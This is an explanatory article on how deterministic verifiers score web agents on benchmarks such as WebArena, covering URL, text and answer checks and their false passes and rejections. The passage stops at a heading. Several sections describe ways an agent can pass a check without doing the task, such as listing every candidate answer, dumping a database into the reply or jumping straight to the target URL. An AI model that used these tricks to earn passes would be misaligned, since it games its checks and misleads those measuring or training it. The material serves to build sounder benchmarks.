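# Deterministic state checks for web-agent tasks: how URL, text, form and DOM verifiers work and how they mislead

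## What a web-agent verifier is and what it can see

A web agent is an AI system that carries out an instruction in a web browser by clicking, typing and moving from page to page until it reports that it has finished. A deterministic verifier is a program that then decides, without using an AI model, whether the agent did what the user asked. It inspects evidence such as the page's address, its text or the site's stored data, and always gives the same verdict, pass or fail, for the same evidence. Researchers use verifiers to score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. Developers use verifiers in training, where a pass earns the agent a reward.

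*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common agent design called ReAct. At each step, a language model receives the user's goal and the latest view of the page, chooses one action, carries it out and looks at the result before choosing again. The view may be a screenshot or a structured description of the page's elements. Some agents use the site's API (the commands it offers to other programs) instead of the page, and some use both.

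An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence, because the model that made any mistake also writes the report. An agent that fills in a form but never presses Save may well report success. People can check the results, but *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) alone has 812 tasks, and every new agent needs a verdict on each of them. *TimeWarp* (2026), a more recent web-agent benchmark, notes that human review is the most faithful method but does not scale. A model judge, which is a language model that decides from screenshots, text or logs, does scale, but it costs more per verdict than a fixed program and can give different verdicts on the same run.

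Another reason to prefer a program is that it can read evidence a screenshot may not show clearly. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop software tasks, gives the example of a spreadsheet that looks right in a shrunken screenshot with thin grid lines. A program that opens the workbook can read exactly which cell holds which value.

Someone has to define success for each task in advance, in terms a program can test. *TimeWarp* warns that careless authoring makes such checks brittle. Unlike a model judge, a deterministic verifier can't adapt to an outcome nobody foresaw, so most of its errors are mistakes its author made before any agent ran.

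### The layers of page state

Suppose a user of an online shop tells an agent, "Set my default delivery address to 12 Elm Street and save it." That change can leave traces in seven places.

The URL, or page address, identifies the site and the page, often with extra parameters after a question mark. The DOM (Document Object Model) is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the site's HTML and that scripts keep changing after the page loads. A verifier searches the tree with a selector, an expression that picks out elements by id, class, role or text. The displayed text is the part of the tree's text that the browser shows. The tree usually also contains hidden text, such as closed menus and unused error messages.

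Control values are the current contents of text boxes, checkboxes and drop-down lists. They are a separate layer because the browser stores them apart from the page's markup. If the agent replaces an old address with "12 Elm Street" in an ordinary HTML form, the text box contains the new address, but the `value` attribute in the markup still contains the old one. The URL, element tree, displayed text and control values together make up the page state, which is everything the browser holds about a page at one moment.

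The remaining places lie outside the page. Browser storage includes cookies and other small data stores that a site keeps on the user's machine, for instance to remember a login or a half-finished form. Network traffic consists of the browser's requests and the responses to them, which carry status codes. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's revision of WebArena, scores agents from recordings of this traffic. The last place is the server's database, where the shop stores the address permanently. Persisted state is data that the application has stored and that survives a page reload.

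These layers often don't match. After the agent types the new street but before it presses Save, the text box shows the new address while the database still holds the old one. Pressing Save sends a request to the server. Some sites display a "Saved" message before the server responds, and the server may still reject the change, for example because the postcode is missing. A verifier that reads one layer checks only that layer, so concluding from it that the user's default address has changed is an inference.

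*ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on single interface components such as date pickers and menus. It builds its tasks around the difference between a draft state and a committed state, which the application has accepted. Its verifiers ignore intermediate selections. In some components a choice takes effect at once, so checking the live state is enough, while in others the agent must press a control such as Apply, Save or OK.

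A verifier can read data that the agent can't see. In WebArena, the agent receives the URL, the list of open tabs and the content of the current tab as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a simplified DOM that lists each element's role, text and properties). The verifier can also query the database. *ComponentBench* keeps the target values in the page's program code, where neither the DOM nor the page text exposes them, and removes attributes that exist only for testing, so that an agent can't read the right answer off the page.

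### Checking the path or checking the outcome

One way to score an agent is to compare its actions with a reference list, such as opening the account menu, clicking "Addresses" and then clicking "Edit". Zhou and colleagues object that many earlier benchmarks did this and so ignored whether the actions worked and whether other actions would have worked too. In the shop, a user can reach the address form from the account menu, from the checkout page or by typing its URL, but a reference list records only one of these routes. Path matching therefore fails correct runs that took a different route. It can also give nearly full marks to a run that did everything except the last click.

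Outcome checking looks at the state a run leaves behind. *VisualAgentBench* (2024), which includes a reduced version of WebArena, gives the usual reason for judging only completion, not the agent's trajectory, which is that a task can have several valid routes.

Path matching has the practical advantage of working on saved copies of pages, without a functioning website. Outcome checking needs a site that changes when the agent presses Save, and a way to restore the data afterwards. Zhou and colleagues therefore built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, which researchers can run on their own machines and reset to a fixed starting state.

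*WebCanvas* (2024), a benchmark that runs on live websites, defines "key nodes" for each task, which are states that every run has to reach. The agent earns a step score at each node, and the task succeeds only if the agent completes them all. The step scores show where a run broke down, which a bare pass or fail cannot. But the method is reliable only if every valid route passes through every key node, and an agent that works through the site's API may skip most of the pages where those nodes are.

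Outcome checking can also miss side effects. A run that sets the correct address but deletes the user's other addresses will pass unless the verifier also checks that those addresses are still there.

### How WebArena's evaluator works

Later benchmarks still use the design that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of longer and more tedious tasks, follows it as the established protocol. *AdaptArena* (2026), which tests how agents adapt to a user's preferences, keeps its combination of a reference URL, JavaScript that finds an element, and that element's expected content.

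Formally, WebArena is an environment with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a set of observations *O* and a transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, which determines the state that follows each action. The agent sees only an observation of the state. A reward function *r*(**a**, **s**) measures success from the run's sequences of actions **a** and states **s**. In practice, this is split into two functions. The function *r*<sub>info</sub>(*â*, *a*\*) compares the agent's answer *â* with a reference answer *a*\*, while *r*<sub>prog</sub>(**s**) examines the states.

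A task file holds everything specific to a task. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, a guide to converting these files to a newer format, lists the fields. Some fields, such as the starting URL and the saved login, set up the run. The evaluation block specifies which types of check apply and what each one needs: reference answers for `string_match`, a reference URL for `url_match`, and a list of page checks for `program_html`.

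A page check has two working parts. The locator fetches the content that matters, and the required values say what that content must include. Depending on what is feasible for the site, the locator may be a database query, an API call or a line of JavaScript that selects an element. One of the worked examples in *WebArena* is an instruction to post a question on the forum, asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The evaluation runs like this:

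1. From the last state of the run, the evaluator works out the URL of the user's latest post.
2. It tests whether that URL contains `/f/nyc`, which shows that the post went to the New York forum.
3. It opens the post and runs `document.querySelector('.submission__inner').outerText`, which returns the text of the element holding the post.
4. It tests whether that text includes "a car in NYC".

The evaluator finds the post on its own, so the page the agent had open when it stopped doesn't matter. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a successor with tasks that depend on images, checks purchases the same way. For "buy the least expensive red blanket", a small function finds the URL of the account's latest order, and the order page must contain both a particular product code and the word "Red".

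Choosing the required values means judging which wordings to accept. In the first version of the WebArena paper, the post had to contain the whole phrase "whether I need a car in NYC". A post that asked "Do I need a car in NYC?" would have failed that check, but it passes the one with the shorter phrase.

Site-navigation tasks use a simpler state check. For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" on the code-hosting site, the evaluator compares the browser's current URL with one reference URL, so the result depends only on where the agent stopped.

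Answer checks examine a string that the agent wrote rather than the state of the site or browser. When a task asks for the customer with the most cancellations, `exact_match` accepts only "Samantha Jones". When a task asks for a name and an email address, `must_include` checks that both appear somewhere in the reply. `fuzzy_match` uses a language model to judge whether the reply means the same as the reference, so it is not a deterministic verifier, even though it is part of the same evaluator. An agent can pass an answer check by guessing, without opening the right page. To pass a state check, it must leave the site or browser in the required condition, but it need not report anything.

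The evaluator then combines the results. OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, the documentation of a program that runs the original WebArena code, describes the combination as multiplicative:

score = string score × URL score × page-content score

The verifier multiplies the results of only the check types named in the task file. Each result is 0 or 1, so the product is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit. Adding a check can therefore turn a pass into a fail, but never a fail into a pass. This can catch more wrong outcomes, but it can also fail more correct runs. If three checks each wrongly fail 2% of correct runs, independently, they will together fail 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, of correct runs.

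The verdict depends on both the task file and the code that reads it. AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, wrote a simplified port of the format. In a copy of the code on GitLink, `fuzzy_match` is a plain search for the reference text, with a note to use a language model later. The URL check looks for the reference URL in the agent's written output, whereas the original checks the browser's address. Support for `program_html` checks is still on the to-do list. Scores from the port and the original evaluator therefore measure different things, even though both use the same tasks.

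### False passes and false rejections

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false pass is a pass for a run that did not do what the user asked, and a false rejection is a fail for a run that did. To count them, somebody has to establish the truth independently, usually by having people review the runs. Here are invented counts for 200 runs:

| | Agent did the task | Agent did not do the task | Total |
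|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier passes the run | 72 | 8 (false passes) | 80 |
| Verifier fails the run | 18 (false rejections) | 102 | 120 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Precision is the share of passes that are correct, here 72 out of 80, or 90%. Recall is the share of successful runs that the verifier passes, here 72 out of 90, or 80%. The benchmark would report a success rate of 40% (80 of 200) when the true rate is 45%. The false passes and false rejections partly cancel in that figure. With 18 false passes instead of 8, they would cancel completely, and the reported rate would be right even though 36 of the 200 verdicts were wrong. A correct success rate therefore doesn't prove that the verifier works. In training, the errors don't cancel, because each false pass rewards a failed run and each false rejection withholds the reward from a successful one.

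Precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the verifier in the table still passes 80% of successful runs and about 7% of failed ones (8 of 110), but now scores a weak agent that succeeds in only 10 of 200 runs. It will pass 8 of those successes and about 14 of the 190 failures, so its precision drops to around 37%. With a strong agent that succeeds in 160 runs, the verifier's errors are mostly false rejections (32, against roughly 3 false passes).

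Web agents have improved greatly since 2023. The best GPT-4 agent that Zhou and colleagues tested completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks. Chow and colleagues report 77.8% for their agent on 581 tasks from the revised version. The task sets differ, but the improvement is clear. As agents improve, false rejections make up a growing share of a verifier's errors, provided that the rates at which it rejects successes and accepts failures stay the same. Those rates may change, because a capable agent's failures can look more like successes than a weak agent's do.

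### A worked example: the delivery address

The shop from earlier can illustrate each kind of check. The account starts with one saved address, 8 Oak Road, which is the default. The address form has boxes for the street, city and postcode, a checkbox labelled "Use as my default delivery address" and a Save button. When a save succeeds, the shop returns the browser to the address book at `/account/addresses`, which shows each saved address on a card and marks the default one.

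To satisfy the user's request, the shop's database must have "12 Elm Street" as the street in this account's default delivery address after the run. A verifier's success condition is the statement about the state that must be true for a run to pass. A verifier author who works only from the browser has to find a condition that can stand in for the database record. Four plausible attempts follow, one for each kind of evidence.

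| Check | What it reads | Success condition |
|---|---|---|
| URL | The browser's address when the agent stops | The path is `/account/addresses` |
| Text | The displayed text of the page where the agent stops | The text contains "12 Elm Street" |
| Form | The street box and the default checkbox on the address form | The box holds "12 Elm Street" and the checkbox has a tick |
| DOM | The element that the selector `.address-card.is-default .street` picks out | The element's text is "12 Elm Street" |

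## URL checks

The URL check is the simplest of the four checks on the delivery address. When the agent stops, the check compares the browser's current URL with a reference written by the task's author. It needs no selector and no access to the shop's database. But it can mislead, because several URLs can lead to the same page and the page shown at a given URL can change over time.

### How the comparison works

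Suppose the agent stops with the browser at `http://Shop.example:80/account/addresses/?sort=newest&page=1#card-2`. A careful URL check has four steps:

1. Read the final address, after any redirect has finished.
2. Split it into parts. Here the scheme is `http`, the host is `Shop.example`, the port is 80 and the path is `/account/addresses/`. The query, after the question mark, holds two named parameters, `sort` and `page`. The fragment, after the `#`, usually marks a place within the page, and the browser doesn't send it to the server.
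3. Normalise each part, which means rewriting equivalent forms in one standard form.
4. Compare the result with the reference, after normalising the reference in the same way.

Some normalisation rules are safe on any site, such as lowercasing the host name and removing the scheme's default port (80 for `http` and 443 for `https`, as listed in the web downloader wpull). Other rules rely on assumptions about how a site behaves. rms-link-checker's *Source code for link_checker.url_utils* treats `/cassini/index.html` and `/cassini/` as the same page, which is usually right, but a server can return different pages for the two. Dropping a trailing slash carries the same small risk.

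A URL check also has to split the query into parameters before decoding it. Some characters appear in URLs as codes, such as `%26` for an ampersand, because a plain ampersand separates parameters. A search for "salt&pepper" therefore has the query `q=salt%26pepper`. A program that decodes the query first will find a search for "salt" and a stray parameter called "pepper".

The author must also choose a rule for comparing URLs. The examples below use `/account/addresses` as the reference unless the rule needs a different one.

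| Rule | Condition for a pass | An address that also passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two addresses are identical | None |
| Prefix | The final address starts with the reference | `/account/addresses/new` |
| Substring | The final address contains the reference anywhere | `/login?next=/account/addresses` |
| Pattern | The final address fits a template, such as `/orders/` followed by any number | The page of any other order |
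| Parameter set | The path matches and the required parameters are present, in any order | `/account/addresses?page=7` |

Usability researchers also have to choose how to match URLs when they test websites with people. UserTesting's *Operators for conditions based on URL* lists "exact", "contains" and "starts with" among the ways to validate a navigation task.

A URL check can compare parameters strictly or loosely. If *Q*\* is the set of name-value pairs in the reference address and *Q* is the set in the final address, the strict version requires *Q* = *Q*\*. The loose version requires only *Q*\* ⊆ *Q*, so it ignores extra parameters.

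### The merge-requests task

WebArena's task "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" shows why this choice matters. The agent has to open the list of merge requests, which are proposals to add code changes to a project, that are assigned to the user. Zhou and colleagues log the agent in beforehand with a saved cookie, so "me" is always the account `byteblaze`. The reference address is `gitlab.com/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`. The path leads to the list of merge requests, and the only parameter filters it by assignee.

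The paper compares URLs with `exact_match`. A literal comparison would fail every run, because a browser's address starts with a scheme and the researchers' copy of the site isn't at gitlab.com. The evaluator has to reconcile the hosts first. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows one way to do this. The task file contains the placeholder `__GITLAB__`, and a configuration file supplies the real host, such as `http://localhost:8012`.

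*Secure-CUA* (2026), a study of how to limit the influence of untrusted content on agents, ran 400 WebArena tasks. It describes the URL check differently, as comparing the final URL with "the required path and query parameters", which suggests a part-by-part comparison. The table applies an exact rule and a loose parameter rule to five possible final URLs. Only the first URL comes from WebArena; the others are invented, and the second assumes that the site shows open requests by default.

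| Final address, without the host | What the page lists | Exact | Loose parameter set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze` | The user's assigned requests | Pass | Pass |
| `/merge_requests?state=opened&assignee_username=byteblaze` | The same requests | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
| `/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze&search=login` | Only the assigned requests that mention "login" | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
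| `/merge_requests?author_username=byteblaze` | Requests the user wrote | Fail | Fail |
| `/merge_requests` | Everybody's requests | Fail | Fail |

Because the exact rule rejects a harmless extra parameter and the loose rule accepts a harmful one, it is better to list the parameters to ignore, as the request-based check in ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* does for names such as `session_id` and `timestamp`. The author may also have to specify values. Here, `state=opened` is harmless, but `state=closed` would show a different list.

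Partial credit doesn't solve the problem either. *AgentBoard* (2024), a benchmark that measures how far an agent got, scores the parts of a WebArena address separately. The domain counts as 1 or 0 and multiplies the rest of the address score, so a wrong domain makes it zero. The parameters get an F1 score, which combines the share of the final parameters that are right with the share of the required ones that are present. The second and third addresses in the table each have two parameters, one of which is required. Both therefore get a parameter score of 2 × (½ × 1) / (½ + 1), or about 0.67, although only one of them leads to the page the user wanted.

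The reference also ties the task to one account. If a developer logs the agent in as a different user, the correct address will end in that user's username and the check will reject every correct run. Another task on the same site, "Open my todos page", avoids this because its address, `/dashboard/todos`, is the same for every user.

### Correct runs that fail

The pairs below, invented for the online shop, show how a correct run can end at an address that differs from the reference.

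| Difference | Reference | Final address |
|---|---|---|
| Order of parameters | `/search?q=chair&sort=rating` | `/search?sort=rating&q=chair` |
| Default parameter | `/orders` | `/orders?page=1` |
| Trailing slash | `/account/addresses` | `/account/addresses/` |
| Encoding | `/search?q=office%20chair` | `/search?q=office+chair` |
| Redirect | `/contact` | `/help/contact-us` |
| Two addresses for one product | `/ergonomic-chair.html` | `/furniture/ergonomic-chair.html` |

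Normalisation can fix differences in parameter order, trailing slashes and encoding. Encoding needs care because a plus sign means a space in form data but a literal plus sign in a path. The WHATWG *URL* standard defines both URLs and the form-data format, so a verifier's author can use a library that follows it instead of writing new decoding rules.

Handling the other three pairs requires knowledge of the site. An author can open the reference address in a fresh browser and record where it redirects, click through the site to see which default parameters it adds, and list every address that leads to the product. The check will still falsely reject any product address missing from the list.

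Single-page applications, which load one page and then redraw it with JavaScript as the user clicks, are harder to check by URL. If such a site keeps its filters in memory, the address may be `/merge_requests` both before and after the agent filters the list. A check that requires the filter in the address will then fail every correct run, while a check that doesn't will pass an agent that never filtered anything. Other applications put the current view in the fragment, and a verifier that discards fragments during normalisation will treat `/#/orders` and `/#/addresses` as the same address.

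An agent can also reach the right page and then leave it, perhaps by opening one of the merge requests to make sure it found the right list. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He et al., 2026) has a category for runs that reach the required state and then carry on, spoil it or fail to stop properly. This was the primary cause of at most one of the 102 failures that its reviewers confirmed. Whether it is fair to fail such a run depends on the request. The final page matters if the user asked the agent to open it, but may not matter if the user asked the agent to find and save something.

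URL checks don't work for an agent that uses a site's API and never moves the browser. Chow and colleagues had this problem with their own agent, so they did each navigation task by hand, found some content unique to the destination page and required the agent to report it. They argue that this preserves the purpose of the task. It does if the user wanted the information, but a user who wanted the page open would get only text. The new check also has the weaknesses of any answer check.

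### Wrong runs that pass

The most basic false pass is a run that opens the right page and does nothing there. ServiceNow describes one from the original WebArena. The agent was supposed to retrieve some data, but it misunderstood the task and only navigated to the page containing the data. The original evaluator passed the run because it checked only the page.

An agent can also skip steps in a task by going straight to a URL, which WebArena allows through its `goto(URL)` action. This is a legitimate shortcut for a request such as "Open my todos page". But if the user asks the agent to add a chair to the basket and then open the basket, an agent that goes straight to `/cart` will pass a URL check even though the basket is empty.

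The expected address may also show the wrong page. When a server can't find a page or fails, the browser usually shows an error message at the requested address. Some sites also show the login form there if the user's login has expired. A verifier that reads the server's status code can catch most error pages, which have codes such as 404 or 500. It may miss the login form, because a server can send one with 200, the code for success.

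Other sites redirect the browser to a separate login page and record the intended destination in a parameter, as in `/login?next=/dashboard/todos`. A path comparison rejects this address, but a substring search for `/dashboard/todos` accepts it. Sites often encode the slashes as `%2F`, which prevents the match unless the verifier decodes the whole address before searching it.

Substring checks can also match the wrong item. In WebArena's forum task, the evaluator looks for `/f/nyc` in the new post's URL. If the forum had a section at `/f/nycjobs`, a post there would also pass this part of the check. The same problem occurs with numeric IDs. For example, ESPN's URL for FC Barcelona's team page contains `/id/83/`, and a search for `/id/83` would also match team 830. Including the final slash prevents this, but splitting the path at its slashes and comparing whole segments avoids the problem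 without relying on the author to remember the slash.

### The check on the delivery address

The shop's URL check passes a run if the final path is `/account/addresses`. The table gives six possible runs, assuming that the form for a new address is at `/account/addresses/new`.

| What the agent does | Final path | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 12 Elm Street as the default | `/account/addresses` | Pass | Pass |
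| Opens the address book and stops | `/account/addresses` | Pass | Fail |
| Saves 21 Elm Street as the default | `/account/addresses` | Pass | Fail |
| Saves 12 Elm Street but leaves the default box empty | `/account/addresses` | Pass | Fail |
| Types 12 Elm Street but never presses Save | `/account/addresses/new` | Fail | Fail |
| Saves 12 Elm Street as the default, then opens the home page | `/` | Fail | Pass |

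The check gets four of the six cases wrong. It correctly fails the agent that never presses Save, because the browser is still on the form. A prefix rule would pass that agent too, because the form's path starts with the reference path.

The shop's developers could send the browser to `/account/addresses?saved=1` after a successful save. A check for that parameter would reject the agent that only opened the address book, unless the agent typed the parameter itself. It would still pass the runs that saved the wrong street or left the default box unchecked. Including the street in the URL would help catch the wrong street, but few shops would do that because URLs end up in browser histories and server logs.

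### Which tasks an address can settle

A URL check suits navigation tasks, where the user wants to end on a particular page and the site gives that page its own address. "Open my todos page" fits well. "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating", an example from Zhou and colleagues, also works if the task's author identified the best-rated chair in advance and the ratings don't change. The URL can match even when the page hasn't loaded properly, so it helps to also test for text or an element that appears only on the intended page.

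The browser's final URL can't show whether an agent changed data correctly, because the same address book page can hold any set of saved addresses. Adding the URL check to a reliable database check wouldn't help with the delivery task. The database check would already reject every wrong run in the table, and the URL check would only add a false rejection of the agent that saved the address and then went to the home page.

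A URL is more useful when the evaluator gets it from the site instead of from the agent's browser, as it does with the new post's URL in the forum task.

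## Visible-text and answer checks

A text check looks for particular words on a page or in the agent's final reply. WebArena uses `exact_match` and `must_include` for both. To check a page, the verifier must first convert the page's tree of elements into a string.

### How a program reads text from a page

Browsers offer several ways to get an element's text, and the results can differ. The `textContent` property joins all the text inside an element. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web developers, notes that this includes hidden text and the code inside `<script>` and `<style>` elements. The `innerText` property takes the page's styling into account. MDN's *HTMLElement* page on `innerText` compares the result to what a user would get by selecting and copying the element's contents.

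*innerText doesn't return display:none or visibility:hidden text* (Hartman, 2007) gives the real example of a table cell that displays "June 2, 2005" but also contains the hidden text "02005-06-02". `textContent` returns both dates, while `innerText` returns only the displayed one, so a search for "2005-06-02" would succeed only with `textContent`.

`textContent` and `innerText` also join text differently. Suppose a table row has a quantity of 1 in one cell and a discount of 0 in the next, with no whitespace between the cells in the HTML. `textContent` returns "10", a number that doesn't appear on the page, while `innerText` puts a tab between the digits.

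WebArena's forum check reads a third property, `outerText`. It returns the same value as `innerText`, according to MDN's *HTMLElement* page on `outerText`. Both can mislead a verifier when the browser isn't rendering the requested element at all, because they then return its `textContent`.

Many sites put a success message in the page from the start and hide it with `display: none` until a save succeeds. The `innerText` of the whole page leaves this message out. But if the verifier selects the message element itself and reads its `innerText`, it gets "Address saved" before the agent has done anything. The check then passes falsely, even though narrowing a check to the right element is usually good practice.

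### Text that a user can't see

Text can be "rendered" without being visible. According to SuikaWiki's *rendered*, a Japanese summary of the HTML standard, an element counts as rendered if it has a layout box, even if it is off-screen or fully transparent. The table shows what a verifier gets when it reads the element around the text. Most of the `innerText` results match tests from Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Chrome.

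| Text | In `textContent`? | In `innerText`? | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message with `display: none` | Yes | No | No |
| A message with `visibility: hidden` | Yes | No | No |
| A fully transparent message | Yes | Yes | No |
| A message behind a pop-up | Yes | Yes | No |
| A message further down the page | Yes | Yes | After scrolling |
| Words the agent typed into a text box | No | No | Yes |
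| Words that the stylesheet adds | No | No | Yes |
| A page embedded in a frame | No | No | Yes |

Browsers have also differed in whether `innerText` includes text inside a box too small to show it. Chromium's test file requires this text to be included but, according to a comment in the file, Chrome skipped it when the box had no width or height. zalan (2022), in *HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box*, reported a similar problem in WebKit, the engine behind Safari. The same check can therefore give different verdicts in different browsers, so a benchmark should use the same browser and version for every run.

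Siteimprove's *Visible text*, part of the documentation for an accessibility checker, uses a stricter definition that treats text that is rendered but not visible as an empty string, apart from whitespace. A verifier can approximate this by checking an element's size, position and opacity, then calling `document.elementFromPoint(x, y)` to find which element is on top at a given point. These checks can detect text behind a pop-up, but not white text on a white background.

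Visibility matters when a message is the evidence that something happened, because a hidden "Address saved" may only be part of the page's template. But if the user asked for a forum post, the post counts even if a cookie banner covers it when the verifier runs.

### Exact matches and required substrings

The agent's reply is already a string, so the verifier can check it directly, either by comparing the whole reply with the reference (`exact_match`) or by searching it for each required string (`must_include`).

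In Zhou and colleagues' task about the customer with the most cancellations, the whole reply must be "Samantha Jones". The table applies this rule literally to some invented replies.

| Reply | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Samantha Jones | Pass | Pass |
| Samantha Jones. | Fail | Pass |
| The customer is Samantha Jones | Fail | Pass |
| Jones, Samantha | Fail | Pass |
| Samantha James | Fail | Fail |

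All the errors are false rejections. A wrong name can pass only if the reference is wrong, perhaps because the data has changed since the reference was written. WebArena avoids such changes by resetting its sites, but benchmarks on live websites can't. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) notes that *AssistantBench*, which uses live websites, includes only tasks whose answers don't change over time. *AssistantBench* therefore can't test questions that need current information.

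Another WebArena task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. Here `must_include` requires both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com".

| Reply | Verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The number belongs to Sean Miller (sean@gmail.com). | Pass | Pass |
| Miller, Sean: sean@gmail.com | Fail | Pass |
| Sean Miller, xsean@gmail.com | Pass | Fail |
| Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com.au | Pass | Fail |
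| Sean Miller uses amy@gmail.com and Amy Brown uses sean@gmail.com | Pass | Fail |

The reply that mentions Amy Brown contains both required strings but gives Sean the wrong email address. `must_include` can't check which facts belong together. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem in a task that compares walking and driving times, and use a language model to check that each time goes with the right mode of travel.

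They chose lenient matching deliberately, arguing that their questions call for specific facts and the exact wording matters less. But if a reply passes `must_include`, any longer reply that contains it will pass too. An agent that isn't sure of the answer can therefore only gain by adding more candidates, and training on this check would reward it for doing so.

### Common errors in text checks

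The table gives one invented example of each of six common errors. Some concern the agent's reply and some concern text on a page.

| Error | Required text | What the verifier finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number inside a longer number | "10" | "The chair has 100 reviews" | False pass |
| Negation | "shipped" | "The order has not shipped" | False pass |
| A list of every candidate | "Friday" | "It arrives on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday" | False pass |
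| Text already on the page | "Shipped" | A status menu that always lists "Pending", "Shipped" and "Cancelled" | False pass |
| A message about another item | "Item removed" | "Item removed", after the agent removed the lamp instead of the chair | False pass |
| A translated or reworded message | "Address saved" | "Adresse gespeichert" | False rejection |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that WebArena's substring matching doesn't handle negation or lists of candidates. They estimate that problems with its answer checks, including its model judge, inflate scores by 1.4–5.2%. They also describe an extreme case of listing in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where an agent can pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by copying the entire database into its reply. Chow and colleagues still used WebArena's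 string checks in 2026, although with ServiceNow's revised task wording.

A check can guard against negation and listing by forbidding certain phrases as well as requiring others. For example, it could require "Friday" and reject any reply that contains another weekday. This would catch the list in the table, but it would also reject "It arrives on Friday, not Monday". For yes-or-no questions, *TimeWarp* can restrict the check to the first sentence, so a later explanation doesn't affect the verdict.

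Text that was already on the page is easier to detect, because the author can run the check on the starting page before the agent acts. If it passes there, finding the text later doesn't show that the agent did anything. This problem is easy to miss with the status menu, because the expected `innerText` of a drop-down list in Chromium's tests includes every option, not just the chosen one.

To catch messages about the wrong item, the author can require the message to include the item's name, if the site shows it there. "Office chair removed" is much better evidence than "Item removed". To avoid translated messages, the author can set the browser's language to English, but this won't help if the site's developers later reword the English text.

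### What normalisation can repair

A verifier can normalise text before comparing it, as it can with URLs. *TimeWarp* ignores differences in capitalisation, spacing, accents, quotation marks and dashes, and removes Markdown formatting and punctuation at the ends of an answer. The reply `**Samantha  JONES.**` and the reference therefore both become `samantha jones`.

Text from a page needs similar treatment. Chromium's tests show that `innerText` keeps no-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but are different characters, and follows capitalisation set by the stylesheet. If the shop's stylesheet displays addresses in capitals, `innerText` returns "12 ELM STREET" even though the HTML contains "12 Elm Street". Either difference would make a literal comparison reject a correct run.

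Normalisation doesn't help with "The customer is Samantha Jones" or "Jones, Samantha", because the extra words and the different order remain. The author can switch to `must_include` to allow extra words, or list acceptable alternatives. OpenJarvis documents an `|OR|` option for alternatives in `must_include`. Every alternative lets more correct replies pass, but a wrong reply might also happen to contain it.

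Too much normalisation can hide real differences. Ignoring accents makes "Peña" and "Pena" the same, which is a problem if a shop has a customer with each name. Ignoring capitals can match two discount codes that differ only in case, and removing punctuation from the start of an answer can turn −5 into 5.

### Word boundaries and typed values

A word-boundary match accepts the required text only if it isn't part of a longer word or number, so "10" doesn't match "100", and "sean@gmail.com" doesn't match "xsean@gmail.com". But if the rule treats every punctuation mark as a boundary, "10" will still match "10,000" and "10.50", and "sean@gmail.com" will still match "sean@gmail.com.au". The method also needs adapting for Chinese and Japanese, which don't normally put spaces between words.

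Typed comparison avoids some of these problems by comparing values instead of characters. The verifier converts both the reply and the reference to the same kind of value, such as a date or an amount of money, and tests whether they are equal. ServiceNow's *Evaluation Data Types* lists types including currency, dates, durations, distances, coordinates and street addresses. The table shows pairs that should count as equal.

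| Type | Reference | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | $1,250.00 | $1250 |
| Date | 2022-03-04 | March 4, 2022 |
| Duration | 2h58min | 178 minutes |
| Distance | 1.5 km | 1,500 m |

The answer to WebArena's travel task is a walking time of 2h58min. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check this answer partly because agents can write the time in many ways. A typed check can handle many of these forms without a model, but it must read "2:58" as hours and minutes, not minutes and seconds.

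Dates and numbers can also be ambiguous. Hyperscience's *Default Data Types*, documentation for software that reads forms, describes a date format that puts the month first in all-numeric dates. Under that format, 04/03/2022 means April 3, but a British shop would mean 4 March. The number "1.250" usually means 1,250 in Germany but 1.25 in Britain. The verifier has to be set up for the conventions the site and the agent use.

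Numbers also need a rule for rounding. If the reference value for a population is 57.7 million and the agent replies 57,712,345, a test for equality will reject the more precise answer. The checker can instead accept a reply *x* if |*x* − *x*\*| ≤ *ε*, where *x*\* is the reference value and *ε* is a set tolerance. A tolerance of 50,000 would accept this reply, but it would be far too loose for a price.

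A verifier has to find the values in an answer before it can compare them. In "The chair costs $40, down from $50", both amounts are prices, so a program can't tell from the type alone which one is the answer. A task can avoid this by asking for a structured reply. For example, ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes a task about monthly orders that asks for a list in which each entry has "month" and "count" fields.

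Requiring a structured answer can also clarify the question. One WebArena task asks for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow found that agents interpreted "full address" differently. One agent included the street, town, county and country. The revised task asks for the name, state and zip code in separate fields. Changing the format alone wouldn't have made that agent's reply complete, because it named only one airport and ServiceNow's sample answer lists two.

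A required format makes the task partly a test of following instructions. An agent that finds the right airports but puts the zip code in the wrong field will fail. Zhu and colleagues count this as a true failure when the user has specified the format. That is reasonable if another program has to read the reply, but less so if the real user would have been happy with a sentence.

Some questions have no single correct value to compare with the agent's answer. ServiceNow changed one such task so that the agent lists the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer, instead of giving the main criticisms of a product. The new answer is easy to check, but the task no longer tests whether an agent can summarise criticism.

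### The text check on the delivery address

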